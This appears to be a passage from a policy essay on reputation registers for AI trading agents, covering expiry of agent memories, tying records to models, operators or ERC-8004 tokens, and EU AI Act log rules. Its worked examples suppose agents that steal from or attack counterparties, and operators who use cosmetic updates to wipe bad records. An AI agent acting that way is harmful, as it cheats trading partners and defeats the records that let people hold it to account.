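Even a register that deletes everything on time can't control what its users remember. Chard and colleagues point out that almost all agent memory belongs to a single agent or organisation. It can include judgments drawn from past events as well as the events themselves. An agent that lost money to a supplier might store the conclusion "avoid this supplier" without the date or the evidence. Deleting the original entry would then leave the conclusion in place. For expiry to work, agents would have to store a date and source with each conclusion and delete all three together.

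American law lets a bank keep its own record of a customer who cost it money. This does limited harm because the customer can usually go to another bank. But one company may run a million copies of an agent, all of which can read the same log. If that company's agents handle much of the trade in a market, its private log works like a shared register with no limit on how long records are kept.

A rule could let a victim remember an offence but forbid it to tell others. With agents, it is hard to say whether the victim is the copy that was attacked, every copy the same company runs, or every agent built on the same model. It is probably most practical to apply the rule to the company as a whole, because an outside auditor can at least check whether data left the company. Checking whether the company deleted its own logs is much harder.

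### What the record belongs to

A deployed agent combines a model with instructions, tools and stored memories, and an operator decides what it does. An old offence is more or less informative depending on which of these caused it.

| Cause of the offence | Who else may pose the same risk | What a model update changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's trained behaviour | Other agents using that version | It may remove the cause |
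| One agent's instructions, tools or memory | Copies with the same setup | Perhaps little, unless the operator changes the setup too |
| The operator's intentions | All the operator's agents, including future ones | Almost nothing |

ERC-8004 attaches ratings to a token, a transferable digital certificate that stands for the agent. The owner can sell the token or change the file that describes the agent, and the ratings stay with the token. The file doesn't have to name the agent's model. In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one developer objected that ratings can't guarantee an agent will behave the same way after a sale. A buyer can therefore inherit a reputation, good or bad, without having earned it.

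Attaching the record to a verified operator would make it harder to escape, since setting up a new company usually costs more than registering a new agent. In the example without a deposit, raising the cost of restarting from $50 to about $105 would be enough to keep the agent honest if its business never recovered. But one badly configured agent could then damage the reputation of all the operator's other agents. Tying records to operators also reduces privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* warns that linking an agent's token, wallet and other identifiers already combines separate activities into one traceable profile.

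### Does an update justify a clean slate?

A model update can be the kind of reset that makes old records misleading in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model. Unlike most changes in a person, it happens on a known date. If the update removed the fault that caused an attack, keeping the record serves little purpose and shuts out an agent that is now safe. In Affonso's comparison of model generations, cooperation rose sharply for one developer and collapsed for another. This suggests that updates can change an agent's behavior a great deal, and that they may make old praise unreliable as well as old complaints.

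But counterparties rarely know what caused an offence. Suppose 90 percent of agents are safe, and there is a 60 percent chance that the model rather than the operator caused an attack. If the operator then switches to an unrelated model, the chance that the agent is safe rises from zero to 54 percent (60 percent of 90). That is a good reason to give the agent a small job or a new test, but it is still far riskier than an agent with no record.

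If every update cleared an agent's record, operators would also use updates to erase bad entries. Changing a version number costs almost nothing, and an operator could do it right after an attack or attack just before a planned update. In the example, suppose an update deleted the bad entry but left the good ones, so that the agent kept all its business. The agent would gain $700 from stealing instead of a $60 fee, so each update would have to cost at least $640 to make stealing unprofitable.

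If an operator wants its agent's bad record cleared because the agent is new, the agent should therefore lose its good record too, which would leave the operator little to gain from a cosmetic update. Independent tests of the specific fault would help, though an operator that attacked on purpose could still behave well during them. Updates that a developer imposes on everyone are better grounds for clearing a record than updates an operator chooses, because the operator can't arrange them after being caught.

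### Hiding a record without destroying it

Investigators need much more of a record than trading partners do. A partner only has to decide whether to deal with an agent, while an investigator may have to work out whether an attack came from the model or the operator. A record can therefore disappear from the register while investigators keep access to it. The American time limit on reporting bankruptcies and China's amnesty for small debts both hide records from lenders without destroying them.

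The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs for a minimum time. Its record-keeping rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, also requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events that could help identify risks or a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects whether the system still complies with the law. Such logs could help an investigator tell a real update from a cosmetic one.

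A separate rule, in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Organisations that use the systems have a similar duty. None of these rules gives trading partners a right to see the logs, so a register could hide an offence after a month while the provider still had to keep the evidence.

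In 2026 the European Union postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many agents that trade with each other will fall into neither group. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator of an older agent may therefore want to describe an update as major to a register, to get the agent's record cleared, but as minor to a regulator, to avoid providing logs.

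The same amendment lets the EU's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems, order companies to keep any data it needs to check whether they are following the law. The office may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act. Agent registers need a similar separation, one that preserves evidence without turning it into another reputation score.

The AI Office generally has five years to penalise a violation, but a company may satisfy the storage rule by keeping its logs for six months if nobody orders it to keep them longer. The office must publish its decisions, with the company's name and any fine, and the amendment sets no date for taking them down. A company could therefore stay on public record for an offence long after the logs of what happened were gone.
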